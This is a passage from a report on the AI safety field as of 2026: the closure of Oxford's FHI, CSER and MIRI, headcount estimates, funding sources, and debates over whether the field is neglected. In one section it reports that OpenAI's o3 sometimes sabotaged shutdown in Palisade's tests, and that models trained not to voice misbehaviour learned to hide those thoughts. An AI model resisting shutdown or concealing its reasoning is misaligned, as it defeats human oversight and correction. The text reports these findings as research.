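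FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and relations between the two deteriorated. According to FHI, the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. The university has said little in public about its reasons, so accounts of the conflict come mainly from FHI's side.

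Some of FHI's work continued elsewhere after the institute closed. Its programme on AI governance, which studied how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, had left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Bostrom left the university.

### CSER: one risk among several

CSER had the slowest start of the four, and the 2015 grant it shared with FHI was far larger than its total funds a year earlier. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) described the plan for the joint centre, whose researchers would study the strategic consequences of AI systems that exceed human abilities in most areas, and the policies that could reduce the risks. This was close to FHI's existing work, and it gave CSER an AI research programme that it did not have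 to build alone.

Cambridge soon had a second centre for such questions, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Tegmark lists among several new projects that started with at least $10 million each. Price, one of CSER's founders, became the new centre's first academic director. CSER kept working on AI but remained a general centre for existential risk, with research on engineered diseases, climate change and nuclear war. FLI, which CSER co-founder Tallinn also helped to start, has paid for the CSER director's post since 2023.

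### Hosts, funders and research in 2026

| Institute | Host | Important funders | AI safety research now |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | None | Tallinn, Musk, Buterin | Pays for others' research; its own work is mainly on policy |
| MIRI | None | Private donors | Mostly policy, with a little technical work |
| FHI | Oxford | Musk (through FLI), Open Philanthropy | None since 2024 |
| CSER | Cambridge | Tallinn, Musk and others (through FLI) | Yes, alongside other risks |

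All four depended on a small circle of donors who already worried about AI. Tallinn supported CSER and FLI and was the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which offered MIRI its matching grant in 2025. FLI, the newest of the four, has funded each of the others.

The institutes fared differently partly because of who hosted them. MIRI could abandon its main line of research after two decades because it needed only its donors' support, not a university's permission. FHI had wealthy backers but could not use their money freely once the faculty had stopped it from hiring. CSER survived at Cambridge, so an institute inside a university was not bound to close. CSER's wider range of subjects may have made it easier for a university to accommodate, but FHI had also worked on many subjects besides AI, and two cases are too few to tell.

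## Who does AI-risk research in 2026

Hawking revised the claim himself. In *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, seven months after his death, he retold the story about the aliens and repeated that little serious research went on outside a few small non-profit institutes. But he no longer named the four institutes, and he added that the situation was now changing, citing the concerns of Musk, Gates and other technology leaders and the open letter of January 2015. The book drew on his archive of talks and essays, so he may have written the passage some years before it appeared.

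The op-ed's claim would be wrong if made in 2026. AI companies and governments now employ hundreds of people on AI safety, and the four institutes are a very small part of the field.

### Counting the people

In the most detailed count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 604 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His earlier count, for 2022, was about 400 in total. For the 2025 figures, he listed all the organisations he could find, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He described each final number as an intuitive guess.

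McAleese's tables list ten people at FLI, five at MIRI and three at CSER, all on the non-technical list. FHI had closed. Those 18 people made up 1.6% of the field's 1,104. In 2014, FHI and MIRI had done almost all of the field's work.

The figure of 18 is probably too low. FLI reports more than 35 full-time staff, and MIRI's 2025 budget was far larger than five people would need. But counting all 35 at FLI would raise the share to only about 4%.

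Readers of the count soon found other errors, both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, while McAleese had counted ten. The same reader objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who work on safety under another name. The list was also missing many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed with the first point. McAleese had listed 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, since the centre also studies AI ethics and related subjects in the humanities.

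McAleese's figures for AI companies drew the most surprise. He listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and accepted that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

A much larger figure for OpenAI came out in May 2026, during the court case between Musk and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). They include people who build product guardrails, write the rules for how models should behave and investigate problems. Few of them would count as researchers under McAleese's definition, so both numbers can be roughly right.

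The careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the field at "a few thousand people". Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that McAleese's total may be an undercount for the reason his critics gave. The charity's estimate also covers a wider set of problems, including small groups using AI to seize power and terrorists using it to design biological weapons. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* acknowledges that not all of these people work on the danger that AI systems will themselves seek power, which is closest to the op-ed's concern. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how it reached its estimate, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it tries to persuade people to enter the field because too few work in it.

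Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Organisers of research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes during the year, about twice McAleese's total, so the field has probably grown. But many fellows are junior, and the field is short of experienced researchers to supervise them.

### Where the researchers work

Sorting McAleese's technical organisations by type gives the following picture for 2025.

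| Type of organisation | Technical FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| University groups | about 130 | 22% |
| Other non-profits and start-ups | about 330 | 55% |

On these numbers, non-profits and small companies still employed more than half of the technical researchers. This result depends heavily on how few people McAleese counted at the large companies. A broader count of safety staff at four of those companies in March 2026 came to about 373. Using that figure in the table would raise the large companies' share to about two-fifths, but would mix two definitions of safety work.

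Even by the low figures, the op-ed's claim is false today, since neither Google DeepMind nor the British government is a non-profit institute.

The British government's AI Security Institute is the largest employer on McAleese's lists, with 50 technical and 25 policy staff. Its work includes testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Office has 50 people, though much of their work is applying the EU's AI law. No government had a comparable body in 2014.

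The newer non-profits tend to specialise. METR, with 31 people, measures what AI systems can do without human help. Redwood Research, with ten, works on "AI control", meaning ways to stop a system from doing serious harm even if it doesn't have the goals its developers intended.

Most of this research consists of experiments on real models, which was hardly possible in 2014. MIRI was then studying corrigibility mathematically, as a problem for machines that did not exist. In 2025 Palisade Research, a small non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. OpenAI's own researchers studied models that write out their reasoning before they act, which gives people a chance to spot bad intentions. They found that training models not to think about misbehaving could teach them to hide such thoughts and misbehave anyway.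 80,000 Hours cites both results as evidence for the danger of power-seeking AI, but calls the evidence as a whole far from definitive. Palisade's experiment found resistance to shutdown in a test and does not show that people would be unable to shut a model down.

### Who pays

Publicly recorded grants for AI safety came to about $128 million from 2014 to 2019 and about $335 million from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026. The later grants averaged about $134 million a year, more than 75 times the $1.75 million that Farquhar recorded for 2014.

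For years AI-risk research relied mainly on funding from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), but governments overtook philanthropists as funders around 2023. Recorded grants include $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and $36.5 million from Canada. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

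These totals are rough. Early grants are harder to trace than recent ones, which makes growth look faster than it was, and the totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Not all money given for safety pays for safety research, either. Open Philanthropy spent $43.2 million on technical safety in 2017, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI for general support.

### Absolute and relative neglect

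The op-ed's complaint is out of date in absolute terms, since the field has grown from roughly ten people at FHI and MIRI, plus a few elsewhere, to more than a thousand. But the problem may still be neglected relative to its size. One rough measure of its size is the effort that goes into making AI more powerful, which has also grown enormously.

Olson (2026) wrote in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat points out that Olson's counting method is not public and that "safety" can cover very different jobs. Safety headcounts range from about 200 at OpenAI to a reported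 two or three at xAI. The 11,000 employees include sales and administrative staff, so safety staff must be a larger share of the companies' researchers.

The gap in money is wider. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion and committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public. All recorded grants for AI safety since 2014 total about $764 million, or half of one per cent of what Anthropic has raised. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance because some of Anthropic's money goes to safety research, but the company's safety budget would have to be huge to close the gap.

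It is harder to tell whether safety research is falling further behind. McAleese found that the number of technical safety researchers had grown by 21% a year, and one reader put the growth of research on making AI more capable at 30–40%. But McAleese's method assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it opened, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when DeepMind had only just started. This inflates the early numbers and makes growth look slower than it was, so safety research could be growing as fast as the rest of AI research.

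Those who think the problem is still badly neglected also compare it with other causes. 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and that the World Health Organization has more than 8,000. These comparisons are only loosely informative because most of those employees are not researchers. McAleese preferred to compare it with big technical projects, and estimated with ChatGPT's help that the Human Genome Project had needed about 3,000 researchers. He thought such projects showed that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader answered that an effort that is too small would be a much worse mistake than one that is too large. That is reasonable if the danger is human extinction, but it doesn't show how many people would be enough.

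One of the two main objections to the claim of neglect is that the counts miss most of the relevant work. Critics could already say this of Farquhar's figures for 2014. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety or reliability, a far larger share than Olson's 3.4%. However, that count includes work on ordinary reliability as well as catastrophic risk, and companies may be more willing to publish safety research than commercially valuable methods.

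The other objection is that the risk is overstated, in which case a thousand people may be plenty. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has called worries about extinction "preposterous" and argued that engineers can make AI safe. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that future AI systems will be tools under human control and will not pursue goals of their own. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while people with strong forecasting records put it at 0.38%.

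The tournament took place before most of the recent progress in AI, so both groups might give different answers now. But even the lower figure is about a one in 260 chance that everyone dies, which would justify far more than a thousand researchers if their work could reduce it noticeably. The sceptics' best argument is therefore that the true risk is much lower still, or that research done now will not help. In a 2023 survey, 70% of AI researchers said that safety research should have a higher priority than it did.

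### Research inside the companies

The people who worried most about superintelligence in 2014 had no part in building it, but many of them now work for the companies trying to do so. They can study the most powerful models before anyone else, use far more computing power than a university could afford, and apply what they learn directly to the next model. Outside evaluators usually depend on the companies for that kind of access.

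But a company can also end research it no longer wants to pay for. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. Kolter testified that other teams at OpenAI had taken over some of the work.

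Companies also influence which problems get attention. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly focused on training and testing models before release, with less work on what happens when people use them. This may be the right emphasis for someone mainly worried about loss of control, since a dangerous enough model could do harm before its release.

Commercial pressure is growing as well. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 partly over safety, is a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company told investors that it must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Mowshowitz, who has long warned about AI risk, thought the filing played down both the danger and what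 Anthropic would give up for safety. He read it as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Good described this process in 1965, and Hawking and his co-authors feared it might leave people behind.

Some employees have left in protest. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril" (Tech Brew, *One exit after another*, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views (Newton, *The AI safety vibe shift*, 2026). Coxon, whose post was also a warning, had helped make the company's models more capable by working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. By late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described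 an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that had helped create it.

In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. There is a good case for leaving, because safety researchers lend their employers credibility and their discoveries can speed up the race they worry about. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it made chatbots much easier to sell. The case for staying is that the companies would probably carry on without them, with fewer people inside who understood the danger or were willing to report it.

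If safety staff can delay or stop the release of a model they think is too dangerous, their departure would remove an important safeguard. Otherwise, they might do more good elsewhere, but the rest of the field would struggle to absorb them all at once. Adding Olson's 373 people to the 330 or so technical staff at non-profits and start-ups would more than double that workforce, and their salaries would need funding. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025, had about ten technical staff that year.
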